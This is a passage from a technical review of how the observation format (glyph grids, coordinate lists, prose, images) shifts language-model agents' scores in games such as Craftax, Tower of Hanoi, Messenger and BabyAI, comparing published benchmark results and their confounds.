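# Observation Format Sensitivity of Language-Model Agents in Grid Worlds and Games

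## How a game state becomes an observation for a language model

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives an observation and responds with an action until the episode ends. When the agent plays a game, the game program holds the true state, such as where the walls stand and how much health the player has left. The model receives only the output of the renderer, a separate piece of code that converts this state into a grid of characters, a list of coordinates, a few sentences, or an image. The observation format is the form of that output. An agent is format-sensitive if it plays better or worse when only the format changes.

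The observation format can have a large effect on an agent's score. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the survival game Craftax, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol earned on average 11.4% of the maximum reward from a grid of symbols, 3.7% from images and 0.3% from the game's original text listing. The rules, actions, rewards and code that ran the model were the same throughout. Five episodes per format is a small sample, but the grid and the text listing both described the game accurately, and the more than thirtyfold gap between their scores still needs an explanation.

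Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed *Craftax* for reinforcement learning, where an agent starts from nothing and learns by trial and reward. They wrote that exploration and memory are "indifferent to the exact nature of the observation", and that pixels merely add a layer of representation learning. This view is reasonable for their agents, because an agent that practises for a billion steps in one format has plenty of time to learn to read it. A language model, however, usually has no practice with the particular rendering and has to read it correctly from the first move.

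### The grid, the tokens and the harness

Most of the evidence comes from grid worlds, which are games where the agent moves one cell at a time on a board of squares. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a grid world using a function that labels every cell of an n × n board as wall, open or goal. The state is the agent's location, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Because the whole board fits in a small table, a standard search algorithm can find the best move from any cell, and a researcher can count how often the agent picks it.

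In that study the model sees the entire board. Arghal and colleagues chose this partly because language-model agents, including frontier models, do badly when they see only part of a grid. They backtrack, which makes it hard to tell whether they lack ability or purpose. Craftax is harder because the player sees only part of the world, a window of 9 rows and 11 columns on one of nine floors. The player earns points for 65 achievements, from simple early tasks worth 1 point to very advanced ones worth 8.

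A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may hold one character or several. A row of five dots might reach the model as five tokens, two, or one, so the boundaries between map cells need not match the boundaries between tokens. Arghal and colleagues wrote their grids so that each cell took up exactly one token, to keep this problem out of their results. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, avoids the problem when it is given an image, but it must then recognise what each patch of colour stands for.

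A harness is the code around the model that builds the prompts, keeps the history or memory and extracts the chosen action from the model's reply. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used two harnesses for Craftax. The Basic harness supplies the game instructions and the running conversation. The Guided Memory harness supplies a longer game guide, advice for the current floor, a scratchpad for plans and a database of landmarks, which the model updates through separate calls every five steps and after important events. Neither harness can play for the model, since each turn still ends in one ordinary game action.

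The harness can affect scores as much as the observation format can. *VISTA* (2026), a harness for the interactive grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports perfect or near-perfect play from a model that scores 40.68 under the benchmark's official implementation. If one laboratory tests a model on text grids in its own harness and another tests the same model on images in a different harness, comparing their scores reveals almost nothing about the effect of using text instead of images.

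### The format swap

The comparison that does say something is the format swap: state, rules, rewards and actions stay the same and only the observation format changes. It is easy to write down. Let s be a state of the game and f a renderer, so that the model sees f(s) instead of s. The agent's policy π then picks an action a with probability π(a | f(s)), or, if the harness keeps a history, with a probability that depends on all the renderings so far. Write J(f) for the expected return, the average total reward of an episode played this way:

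J(f) = E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ]

Now replace f by another renderer g and touch nothing else. The agent's format sensitivity between the two is

Δ(f, g) = J(f) − J(g)

and an agent to which the format makes no difference has Δ = 0 for every pair of renderers.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier study of trained agents, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) kept the states, actions, rewards and transitions of a decision process fixed and varied only the function that maps states to observations. To detect agents that rely on irrelevant features, they built each observation from a useful part that never changes, such as the avatar and the monsters, and an irrelevant part that does, such as the background texture. A policy that ignores the irrelevant part earns the same reward under every observation function. Changing the observation format for a language model is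 more drastic because the useful part also takes a new form. A tree is a small symbol in one format and the line "0, -1: tree" in another, and the two may share no feature that a policy could use.

A comparison of observation formats should keep the model, game seeds, memory and action names the same. Creus Castanyer and colleagues, for example, ran every format on the same five seeds in the same harness. The instructions can't stay entirely the same, though, because they have to explain the format. A grid of symbols needs a legend, and a list of coordinates needs a sentence about which way the axes point.

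A large Δ can result from a small difference in how well the model reads each observation, because Δ compares whole episodes and errors compound over an episode. An agent that reads its observation correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets through 200 steps without a misreading in only about 13% of episodes. One wrong step also puts the agent in a different place from its counterpart in the other format, so from then on the two agents are no longer observing the same states.

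### One Craftax state in three formats

Creus Castanyer and colleagues show the opening state of one Craftax game in all three formats. The player stands in a field, facing up, with trees nearby, water to the right and some stone around the edges.

The first format is a text grid: a two-dimensional layout of characters, one per cell, usually with a legend. People call it an ASCII grid when it uses plain keyboard characters and a glyph grid when, as here, it uses Unicode symbols. These are four of its nine rows, with the legend entries they need:

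```
·S·♣·····≈S
·S♣♣·♣···≈S
S····↑···≈≈
S··♣·····≈≈

· - grass or path     ♣ - tree
S - stone             ≈ - water
↑ - you, facing up
```

Craftax's original text renderer produces a coordinate list, which names each cell with its position and does not lay the cells out in two dimensions. It runs to 99 entries, one for every cell of the window. Here are six of them:

```
-1, -1: grass
0, -1: tree
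1, -1: grass
...
-1, 0: grass
0, 0: grass
1, 0: grass
```

The positions are relative to the player, who is always at (0, 0). Positive x points right and positive y points down.

A player may need to know what is directly above them. A person looking at the glyph grid finds the arrow, sees ♣ one line up, and learns from the legend that it is a tree. A language model receives the grid as one long string. The arrow is the sixth character of its row, so the model has to find the sixth character of the previous row, which is about twelve characters earlier if the line break counts as one character. However the model does this internally, it has to work out the column from a sequence.

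With the coordinate list, the reader searches for an entry instead of counting. To find the cell above the player, the reader has to know that the player is at (0, 0), work out that "above" means subtracting one from y, and find the entry for (0, -1), which is the 39th of the 99. The entry for the player's own cell comes eleven lines later, so vertically adjacent cells are far apart in the text. A reader who assumes that y grows upward, as in school geometry, looks up (0, 1) instead, finds grass, and wrongly concludes that the way is clear. Questions that involve many cells, such as whether a path leads around the water, are harder because the reader has to rebuild the map first.

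In the image, the tree is a sprite just above the player's sprite, so the model doesn't have to count anything or remember an axis. But it has to recognise both sprites and work out from the player's sprite which way the player faces. The glyph grid shows this direction with an arrow, and the list includes the line "Direction: up".

Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that their scores may reflect how glyphs present the game, since the model doesn't have to reconstruct a map from coordinates or identify objects by sight. This is plausible, but the three formats contain different information, which weakens the explanation.

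### Why two formats are seldom equal in information

The first and third characters in the top row of the glyph excerpt are both dots, but the coordinate list shows that the first cell is path and the third is grass. The glyph renderer uses one symbol for both, so a reader can't recover the difference from the glyphs. It also prints the player's arrow in place of the terrain underneath, which the list gives as "0, 0: grass", and creatures hide the terrain in their cells in the same way.

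The coordinate list also omits information that other formats include. It gives only relative positions, while the status lines beside the glyph grid include the player's absolute position, row 24 and column 24. The list gives the light level as a number. The image shows light and shade continuously, while both text formats use a threshold to classify each cell as visible or dark.

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) offers a test for which of these differences matter, though Irpan and Song devised it for benchmarks that train agents on some variants of a game and test them on others. It requires that a single policy be optimal in every variant, so the agent must receive all the information it needs to predict the best action. Applied to observation formats, the test implies that a renderer may merge two states without harm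 if the same action is best in both. Merging grass with path is harmless for an agent that only needs to walk across them, but harmful wherever the game's rules treat the two differently.

Missing terrain cannot explain the coordinate list's score in Craftax, because it did worst by far despite describing the terrain more fully than the other text. Absolute position is a more plausible explanation, since the Guided Memory harness that Creus Castanyer and colleagues used for this comparison stores landmarks by row and column. Some of the glyph format's advantage might come from the status line that gives this position rather than from the grid.

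An observation can contain the full game state and still be useless to an agent. Irpan and Song borrow from cryptography to construct extreme observation functions, and encryption illustrates the problem. An encrypted map contains every fact about the state, but an agent without the key can't use any of them. Comparing two formats therefore can't separate missing information from a model's failure to extract it, unless someone has checked that both formats contain the same information.

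Prose descriptions, which state in sentences what is near the agent, tend to leave out more than they seem to. *Agentick* (Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth, 2026), a benchmark of 37 grid-world tasks, shows one state of a key-and-door puzzle in five formats: a text grid, prose, a structured dictionary, an image drawn at an angle, and raw arrays of numbers. The prose mentions "a closed gold door to your right (3 steps)". The dictionary places the agent at (1, 4) and the door at (3, 5), so the door is two columns to the right and one row down, but the prose gives only the direction "right". An agent that took the prose literally and walked right would hit a wall at (3, 4) on its second step. The text grid shows that wall, while the prose does not mention any of the walls inside the room.

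Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth list among the benchmark's limitations that its formats do not all carry the same information. They give the example of the angled image, in which perspective may hide some tiles behind others.

Formats can also add information that is not part of the state. A legend that reads "lava" or "coal ore" lets the model draw on what it has read about lava and coal. The prose in Agentick names a gold key and a closed gold door, which comes close to explaining the puzzle. A number in a grid of numbers, the usual text format for ARC-AGI-3, gives no such hint, and an orange square in an image gives none until the model recognises it. When a model does better with named objects, it may be reading the map better, or it may just be using the hints in the names.

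### Misreading, bad choices and other goals

In the Craftax field described earlier, an agent tasked with collecting wood might walk left even though a tree is directly in front of it.

The agent could have walked left for any of three reasons. It may have misread the observation, meaning that it failed to extract the current state and formed a false belief about it. For example, it may have mixed up the axes and mistaken the adjacent tree for grass. It may instead have read the map correctly but chosen badly, heading for two trees a few columns to the left without considering that it was already next to one. Or it may have read the map correctly and chosen well for a goal that nobody gave it, such as reaching the stone at the left end of the row.

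Presenting the same puzzle in two formats can help distinguish misreading from bad choices. *VisGym* (2026), a collection of environments for multimodal agents, makes this comparison on four symbolic tasks, including a maze and a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-5 did much better with text than with images on most of them, often with three to four times the success rate. The paper concludes that the model's main bottleneck is visual grounding (reading the picture), not long-horizon reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such clear pattern, which the paper suggests may reflect limits in both perception and planning. Inferring a reading problem from better performance with text is sensible but not conclusive, because a format can make choosing easier as well as reading. For example, a coordinate list lets an agent calculate a distance by subtraction instead of counting squares on a grid.

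Misreading matters for goal attribution, the inference from an agent's behavior to what it is trying to bring about, because that inference usually assumes the agent knows where things are. An observer who sees the agent leave the tree and head for the stone may conclude that it prefers stone. But if the agent believed there was grass in front of it, the move is not evidence that it prefers stone or that it doesn't want wood. Arghal and colleagues make the more general point that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behavior. They therefore look inside the model as well. They train probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, to reconstruct a decoded map, an estimate of the layout the model believed it was in. They can then check whether an action that makes no sense on the real board makes sense on the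 decoded map.

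## Text grids, coordinate lists and prose compared in the same games

Studies that swap text formats inside playable games disagree about which format is best. GlyphBench and Agentick both favour grids of symbols, but they share three authors, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent results would be. *State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) found prose to be the most reliable format across seven models.

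### Craftax with glyphs, pixels and a coordinate list

The widest gap between formats comes from GlyphBench's Craftax comparison. Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) on the full nine-floor game. Each model played five episodes per format with the Guided Memory harness and high reasoning effort. Glyphs gave the highest mean reward for all three models.

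The maximum reward is 226 points, so Sol's 11.4%, 3.7% and 0.3% amount to about 26 points per episode with glyphs, 8 with pixels and 0.7 with the coordinate list. With the list, Sol earned less on average than the single point for a beginner's task.

Five episodes are too few to estimate the ratio between these numbers precisely. A 95% t interval around a five-episode mean extends about 1.24 standard deviations of the episodes on either side (2.78/√5). The finding that glyphs ranked first is more reliable because it held for all three models.

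Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that the agent did badly with the list because it had to rebuild the map from coordinates, but this doesn't explain very well why it earned almost nothing. Rebuilding the map certainly makes it harder to plan a route around a lake, but to chop down a tree in front of it, an agent only needs the entry for the cell it faces. A score below one point suggests a more basic failure, such as the mix-up over the y axis described earlier. Counting how often the agent tried to chop, mine or drink where there was nothing to use would help to decide between the two explanations.

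### Absolute position and the landmark memory

The glyph display gives the player's absolute position and the coordinate list does not, which could matter a great deal for the landmark memory of the Guided Memory harness. An example in the harness's instructions records a large lake at row 20, column 30. An agent given its own position can work out such an entry by simple addition. The list gives only the water's relative position, say four cells to the agent's right, so the agent has to track its own position by counting moves. If a tree blocks a move and the agent counts it anyway, the count will be off for the rest of the floor.

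The pixel condition is the best evidence that this handicap is not the main cause. Craftax's image shows the surroundings and a panel with inventory and health, and GlyphBench's description of it mentions no row or column. So Sol seems to have lacked its absolute position with pixels too, yet it scored about twelve times as much as with the list. The missing position might explain part of the glyphs' lead over pixels, but it can't explain why the list did so much worse than pixels.

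The landmark database also did little for Sol at this reasoning effort. With glyphs, Sol scored only slightly lower in the Basic harness, which has no database, and Luna scored higher there. The database and the extra guidance helped at maximum effort, where Sol reached 15.8% with Guided Memory while the Basic harness levelled off near 11%. Because the Basic harness also shows the position, this comparison rules out the database as an explanation but not the position line.

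The memory may still have hurt the agent that read the list. If the agent stores a lake at the wrong coordinates, it may later walk to a place where there is no water. To limit this, the harness instructs the model to trust the observation over its memory. It also summarises which coordinates the agent has visited, which may have revealed the agent's position even without the position line. Adding that line to the coordinate list, or deleting it from the glyph display, would easily show how much it matters, but GlyphBench reports neither run. Based on the numbers, I think the missing position line is a minor cause of the list's failure, most of which is still unexplained.

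GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% in one exploratory Craftax episode of 2,304 steps, with glyphs, Guided Memory and maximum effort. A strong model can evidently get far with a text grid, but no Astra episode used pixels or the list, so Astra might have done just as well with another format.

### Four games from BALROG

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested a glyph grid on four games from BALROG, a benchmark that gives language models text and image interfaces to existing games. They compared the grid with BALROG's original text interface in paired episodes for five models.

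The original interfaces differ by game. In BabyAI, where the agent carries out short instructions in a grid world, the text describes visible objects and their positions relative to the agent. In Baba Is AI, a puzzle whose rules are blocks that the player can push, the text gives horizontal and vertical offsets. In Crafter, the simpler game that Craftax expands, the text gives the distance and direction of nearby terrain and creatures. MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks built on the game NetHack, provides descriptions of the surroundings and an ASCII map.

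Glyphs raised 12 of the 20 mean scores, left five unchanged and lowered three. All five models improved on Crafter, so the other three games had seven increases, three decreases and five ties. A fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, but they support glyphs well in Crafter and only weakly in the other games. Crafter is also the game most like Craftax, so its results are useful as a replication but are weak evidence that the advantage extends to other kinds of games.

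Astra's score on MiniHack rose from 65% to 85%, the largest gain of the twenty. MiniHack's original interface already had a map, and only the way the map was drawn and the text around it changed, so the gain isn't evidence that grids work better than prose. It is probably also partly luck, since it is the largest of twenty differences. If the gain persists with more episodes, it would mean that one of the strongest models available is still sensitive to the choice between two text grids.

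### Agentick's grid and its prose

Agentick covers many more tasks, so it needs a score that is comparable across them. Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth use the oracle-normalized score, or ONS:

ONS = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_oracle − R_random)

Here R is the return that each player earns on a task. The oracle is a hand-written program that can query the true state and search for paths. If the random player earns 0.1, the oracle 0.9 and the agent 0.3, the agent's ONS is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A score of 0 matches the random player and 1 matches the oracle, though an agent can exceed 1 because some of the oracles are not optimal. The benchmark averages scores over 37 tasks at four difficulty levels, with 25 seeds for each task and level, for a total of 3,700 episodes per configuration.

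Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth compared formats using four small Qwen models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. Each model played with an ASCII grid and with prose, under two prompts. One prompt limited the answer to an action number, and the other called for two to four sentences of reasoning first. They report that the grid consistently beat prose. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 on the grid and 0.181 on prose.

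Reasoning affected scores much more than format did, multiplying them by 3 to 10 across the models and formats. On the grid, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 0.023 to 0.228. The multiple is so large partly because 0.023 is barely above random play, but the gain of 0.205 is still more than four times the gap between the formats. A format can hardly help a model that writes down a move without reasoning first. Even in the reasoning runs, models had only 100 tokens per answer, which left little room for counting along a row.

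The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.228 runs from 0.16 to 0.29 and includes 0.181, so the gap of 0.047 is less certain than one might expect from 3,700 episodes. The two formats may still differ, because both faced the same seeds and a paired comparison can detect smaller differences than two separate intervals can.

A bigger worry is that the prose version of the key-and-door puzzle leaves out the walls. Both prompts also show the model only the current observation, so an agent that walks into an unmentioned wall gets the same description again, with no sign that the move failed, and may well repeat it. If Agentick describes its mazes in the same way, an agent that reads prose knows almost nothing about their layout. The grid's lead of 0.047 would then be surprisingly small, and the missing walls might account for all of it.

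Agentick tested its larger models only with the grid, so their scores, such as GPT-5 mini's 0.309, don't show whether they would have done better or worse with prose.

In Agentick, Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth trained Qwen3.5-4B on 250,000 examples that paired an ASCII grid with the oracle's action. The model's score without written reasoning rose from 0.023 to 0.447, and asking for reasoning no longer helped (0.444). The training taught the model to choose moves as well as to read grids, so the gain doesn't measure reading alone. The released data also include a prose version of each state. Training a second copy of the model on the prose versions would test whether language models fit the claim by Matthews and colleagues that the form of the observation hardly matters to an agent that has had time to learn it.

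### Prose in Tower of Hanoi and Messenger

Wong and colleagues built each prompt from a game manual, an encoding of the current observation and history, and a list of actions. They kept the manual and the list of actions fixed within each game. To compare formats, they tested seven open-weight models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model ten times per format, except the largest, Llama3.3-70B, which they ran five times. Each run had ten episodes of Tower of Hanoi or twenty of Messenger. Scores range from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for completing the task.

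In Tower of Hanoi the player moves three disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The prose version says in words which disk is where on each peg. The starting position in the other two main formats looks like this:

```
dictionary:  'A': [2, 1, 0], 'B': [], 'C': []
matrix:      [[2, 1, 0], [-1, -1, -1], [-1, -1, -1]]
```

Messenger is a grid world in which the agent has to fetch a message and carry it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Three objects on the board serve as the message, goal and enemy, and the game refers to them by synonyms that change. The prose version lists the objects and their distances. The symbol grid shows the board as rows of characters with a legend.

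These are the mean scores that Wong and colleagues report for the formats that matter most here:

| Model | Hanoi: prose | Hanoi: dictionary | Hanoi: matrix | Messenger: prose | Messenger: prose with own position | Messenger: symbol grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
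| Llama3.1-8B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Phi4-14B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Prose helps Llama3.3-70B the most. Its Hanoi score was 0.67 with prose, 0.27 with the dictionary and 0.22 with the matrix, though all three describe the same three disks. These formats contain almost the same information, more nearly so than any of those in Craftax or Agentick. One exception may be that the brackets don't mark which end of the list is the top of the peg, so a model that reads the list in the wrong order might try to move the bottom disk.

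The case for prose in Hanoi depends heavily on Llama3.3-70B. Averaged over all seven models, prose scores 0.31 and the dictionary 0.25, but without Llama3.3-70B both average 0.25. That model's score of 0.67 also has a standard deviation of zero over five runs, which suggests that it played much the same moves each time and that the runs were closer to one observation than to five. Wong and colleagues call prose the most robust format, which fits the Hanoi scores better than "best" would, because prose was never far behind, whereas the dictionary and the matrix each made some models play very badly.

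Wong and colleagues also found that some agents given the matrix mistook the −1 that fills an empty slot for a disk. With the dictionary, LLaVA-7B kept trying to take disks from empty pegs, while more successful agents used the empty brackets to rule out such moves. Wong and colleagues suspect that models trained more on code and structured output cope better with dictionaries, and cite DeepSeek-R1-14B and Qwen2.5VL-7B as examples. DeepSeek-R1-14B fits this well, since its score rose from 0.33 to 0.45. Qwen2.5VL-7B scored exactly 0.33 with prose, dictionary and matrix, with no variation between runs in any format. This could mean that it read all three equally well, or that it made the same opening moves whatever it read.

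Messenger is the more direct challenge to GlyphBench because it compares prose with a text grid in a grid world. The grid scored lower than prose for six of the seven models and tied for the seventh. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.58 with prose and 0.39 with the grid. Wong and colleagues found that agents given the grid often failed to work out which object was the enemy, which held the message and which was the goal. In their printed example, the legend assigns E to a fish, M to a scientist and G to a robot. An agent has to look up the letter in the legend to get the object's name, then match that name to a synonym in the manual to learn the object's role. An agent given prose can skip the first step. Craftax's legend is easier to use, with S for stone and C for coal ore, and the player doesn't need to work out which object is the enemy.

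### Adding positions to prose

Some formats in these studies are hybrids, and their results are relevant to the question of absolute position in Craftax. When Wong and colleagues added the agent's own position to the Messenger prose, only two of seven models improved. DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.58 to 0.75, and one other model gained 0.03. The remaining five got worse, including LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B, which fell from 0.43 to 0.23.

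Directions may explain even DeepSeek's gain better than coordinates do. The printed example of plain prose gives only distances, such as a sword 5 steps away. The example with the agent's position also gives directions, such as a dog one step to the east. If these examples are typical, an agent with plain prose has to take a step and see whether the distance shrinks, while the other agent can walk straight towards the object.

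Another hybrid, which put a list of coordinates above a prose view, did about as well as plain prose for most models but lowered DeepSeek's score to 0.44. Agents often moved away from their targets, which Wong and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of deriving directions from coordinates. The printed example suggests one possible cause. The agent is at (5, 5) and an airplane is at (5, 3), and the prose below places the airplane two steps to the west, so the first number must be the row. A model that reads the first number as x, as most people would, puts the airplane above or below the agent. Craftax's list puts x first, so a model that carried the convention from one game to the other would misread the coordinates.

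*Evaluating LLM Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compares natural language, structured symbols and a hybrid of both in games where the agent sees only part of the world. It also has models commit to several actions at each decision. An agent that plans five moves at once reads its surroundings a fifth as often, but each misreading can spoil five moves instead of one. The study shows how to include hybrids in a format comparison, but its abstract doesn't rank the three formats and so gives no evidence for or against grids.

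### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement arises because the papers use similar labels for different formats. The "text" that did worse than glyphs in Craftax was a list of 99 cells, not prose. Agentick's "language" is prose that leaves out walls. Wong and colleagues' "natural language" is a few short statements about three objects or three pegs, and their "symbolic" formats include dictionaries and matrices that don't depict a space. A glyph grid can therefore outperform a 99-entry list in Craftax, and prose can outperform a matrix in Tower of Hanoi, without contradiction.

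In the remaining comparisons, prose beat a grid in Messenger, while a grid beat prose in Crafter and Agentick. A reasonable guess is that grids help when the agent's choices depend on the layout, and prose helps when they depend on what the objects are. In Crafter, much depends on the terrain, such as whether water blocks the way or which tree is close to some stone. Describing all of this in sentences takes a lot of text or leaves much of it out. The printed Messenger board has only three objects and no walls, and the agent mainly needs to know what the objects are. The grid is almost entirely dots, and it replaces the objects' names with letters. The guess fits the results, but I would trust it more if someone had proposed it before seeing them and tested it by varying the importance of layout and object identity within a single game.

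The studies also used different models. Wong and colleagues used older open-weight models, while Creus Castanyer and colleagues used GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may be better at reading grids. Model size alone is a poor explanation, because Agentick's Qwen models are among the smallest in any of these studies and did better with the grid, while Llama3.3-70B, by far the largest in its comparison, did better with prose. The amount of reasoning may also matter, since GPT-5.6 could reason at length before each move in Craftax, whereas Wong and colleagues asked for an action and a concise reason.

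Memory can also shift the results as much as format can. Wong and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-14B on Messenger using prose observations, and it scored 0.53 with the full history in the prompt and 1.00 with a running summary of at most 25 tokens. No change of format moved its Messenger score that far. The studies handle history differently, and a format that does poorly with a long history might do fine with a short one.

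### Combinations that nobody has tried

None of these studies varies format, type of game and model generation together. Craftax has the most dramatic result but no prose condition, so it is unclear whether grids beat sentences there. Messenger has no results from a 2026 frontier model. If GPT-5.6 Sol performed better with the grid than with prose in Messenger, the age of the models would explain most of the conflict between the studies. If it performed better with prose, the type of game would explain most of it.

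Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared formats only at high reasoning effort and varied effort only with glyphs, so their results don't show whether the gap between formats depends on effort. More reasoning might close the gap by letting Sol rebuild the map from the coordinate list, or widen it by letting Sol make better use of the glyphs. Agentick tests formats with and without a reasoning prompt, but only for small models with a limit of 100 tokens.

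The most useful missing experiment would also give the agent the same information in every format. A grid, a list and a prose description could all include the walls, the agent's position, an explanation of the axes and the same names for objects. The Tower of Hanoi comparison comes close to this, but the game has no map. In the grid worlds, every comparison so far has changed the information available to the agent as well as the format.

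## Images compared with text

In Craftax, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a third as much with images as with a glyph grid. Models also did worse with images in some other comparisons, but in certain games images did not hurt performance, and in one puzzle every model did better with images than with text.

### An image added to the text

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, November 2024), an early comparison, tested seven vision-language models, all since replaced by newer ones, on existing games. The agent received either a text description, such as "a wall 5 steps ahead", or the same description plus an image of the current state. The history of up to 16 earlier observations stayed in text.

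This isn't a format swap, because the second condition only adds something. That makes a lower score easier to interpret. If f(s) is the text and g(s) the image, an agent that sees both can ignore g(s) and play as before, so the best achievable return can't fall:

max J(f and g) ≥ max J(f)

If adding an image to the text lowers a model's score, the image must have disturbed how the model read the text or chose its moves, since no information was taken away.

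These are the scores out of 100 for BabyAI and for the benchmark as a whole:

| Model | BabyAI: text | BabyAI: text and image | All games: text | All games: text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 62.0 | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 82.0 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 72.0 | 66.0 | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.4 | 58.4 | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 38.0 | 17.4 | 15.4 |
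| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.0 | 43.2 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |

Five of the seven models did worse in BabyAI with the image. GPT-4o's drop of 15.6 points is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of 14 points is only about 1.6 times the standard error. Paglieri and colleagues write that every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro declined in BabyAI, but their table shows Claude's gain.

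The averages over all games are harder to compare because only the text average includes TextWorld, one of the six games, which has no visual component. Both Gemini models scored zero on TextWorld because Google's interface flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. Excluding that zero multiplies a six-game average by 6/5, which raises Gemini 1.5 Pro's text average from 21.0 to 25.2. Its apparent gain from images then almost disappears, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's tiny gain becomes a loss of nearly three points.

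To test whether the models were just unfamiliar with flat tile graphics, Paglieri and colleagues rendered Crafter in 3D with Minecraft's models and textures, which are common on the web and probably in training data. Performance didn't improve, and in some cases got slightly worse. This is evidence against unfamiliar artwork as the main cause, though a 3D scene may also make cells harder to count, which could have offset any benefit from the familiar artwork.

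They attribute Claude 3.5 Sonnet's better results partly to its training on computer use, which requires acting on screenshots. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it without access to the training.

Scores from text observations have risen a lot since then. The 2024 models scored close to zero on MiniHack, while GPT-6 Astra reached 65% with the original text interface in GlyphBench's runs. It is harder to tell whether adding an image still hurts performance. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, which takes its results from the benchmark's official leaderboard, describes the observations as text, so rising scores there show better play from text but don't measure the effect of adding images.

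### Four puzzles drawn in characters

*VisGym*, where GPT-5 did much better with text, replaced the image with an ASCII drawing instead of showing both. It did this for four tasks: the maze, the sliding-block puzzle, a puzzle of fitting patches together (Patch Reassembly), and an equation made of matchsticks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text than with images on one of the four tasks, worse on another, and showed no significant difference on the remaining two. The task where it did worse must be the matchstick equation, because every model did better with the picture on that task.

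One reason may be that Gemini had less to gain from a text version because it could already read the pictures well. It did better than GPT-5 on the picture versions of both the maze and the sliding blocks, and *VisGym* describes its low-level visual perception as good. Gemini may still have the planning limits that *VisGym* suggests, since a model can read a maze well enough and plan a poor route through it.

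The two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V, struggled in both formats, so the small gap between their text and image results is not evidence that they read images well. An agent that can't solve a puzzle in either format shows no gap, whatever the reason it fails.

#### Why the matchsticks reversed the order

In the matchstick puzzle, the player moves sticks to make an equation true. The text version draws the equation in the style of FIGlet, a program that builds large letters out of keyboard characters. A 7 in this style looks roughly like this:

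```
 _____
|___  |
   / /
  / /
 /_/
```

A person sees the whole 7 at once, but a language model receives the equation line by line. The strokes of the 7 arrive in five pieces with parts of the other digits in between, and the model has to line them up by column. *VisGym* gives the irregular shapes and spacing of this lettering as the likely cause of the reversal.

In effect, the text version is a worse picture of the same puzzle. The puzzle could instead be written as a short list of the filled stick positions in each digit, but *VisGym* did not test this. If models did well with such a list, the reversal would be due to drawing the puzzle with text characters. If they still did better with images, something about the puzzle itself would have to favour pictures.

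#### How much the image agents relied on words

The agents with images also received text feedback after each action on whether the move had worked, for example that it had run into a wall. *VisGym* removed this feedback from four tasks, including the maze, the sliding blocks and the matchsticks, and the average performance of all the models dropped. Seeing the board before and after a move was evidently not enough for them to tell whether it had succeeded. Without this feedback, an image agent would probably have fallen further behind the text agent.

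Some of GPT-5's deficit with images could come from outdated pictures in the prompt, even if the model could read the latest one correctly. *VisGym* normally gives models the full history of the episode, but in a separate test with images, models tended to do best with about four turns of history and worse with all of them. Repeating the comparison between text and images with only the current observation would show how much of the gap remains.

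### Asking agents what they see

An agent's description of the board can reveal whether it misread the board, which its score can't. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected such descriptions in Sokoban and MiniGrid. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. The paper used the Sokoban implementation from *lmgame-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark of language models on games. MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds with objects such as keys and doors.

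In each game, a planner agent sets a sub-goal, such as moving a box to a certain place, and an actor agent chooses the moves. Both also describe the current state in a fixed format. In Sokoban, they give the number of boxes, targets, and boxes already on targets, and the contents of the four cells around the player. In MiniGrid, they count the visible keys and the locked, closed and open doors, and say what is in the cell in front of the agent.

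In one Sokoban level, the actor pushed a box right twice when the correct sequence was right and then up. The box ended up one column too far to the right and got stuck.

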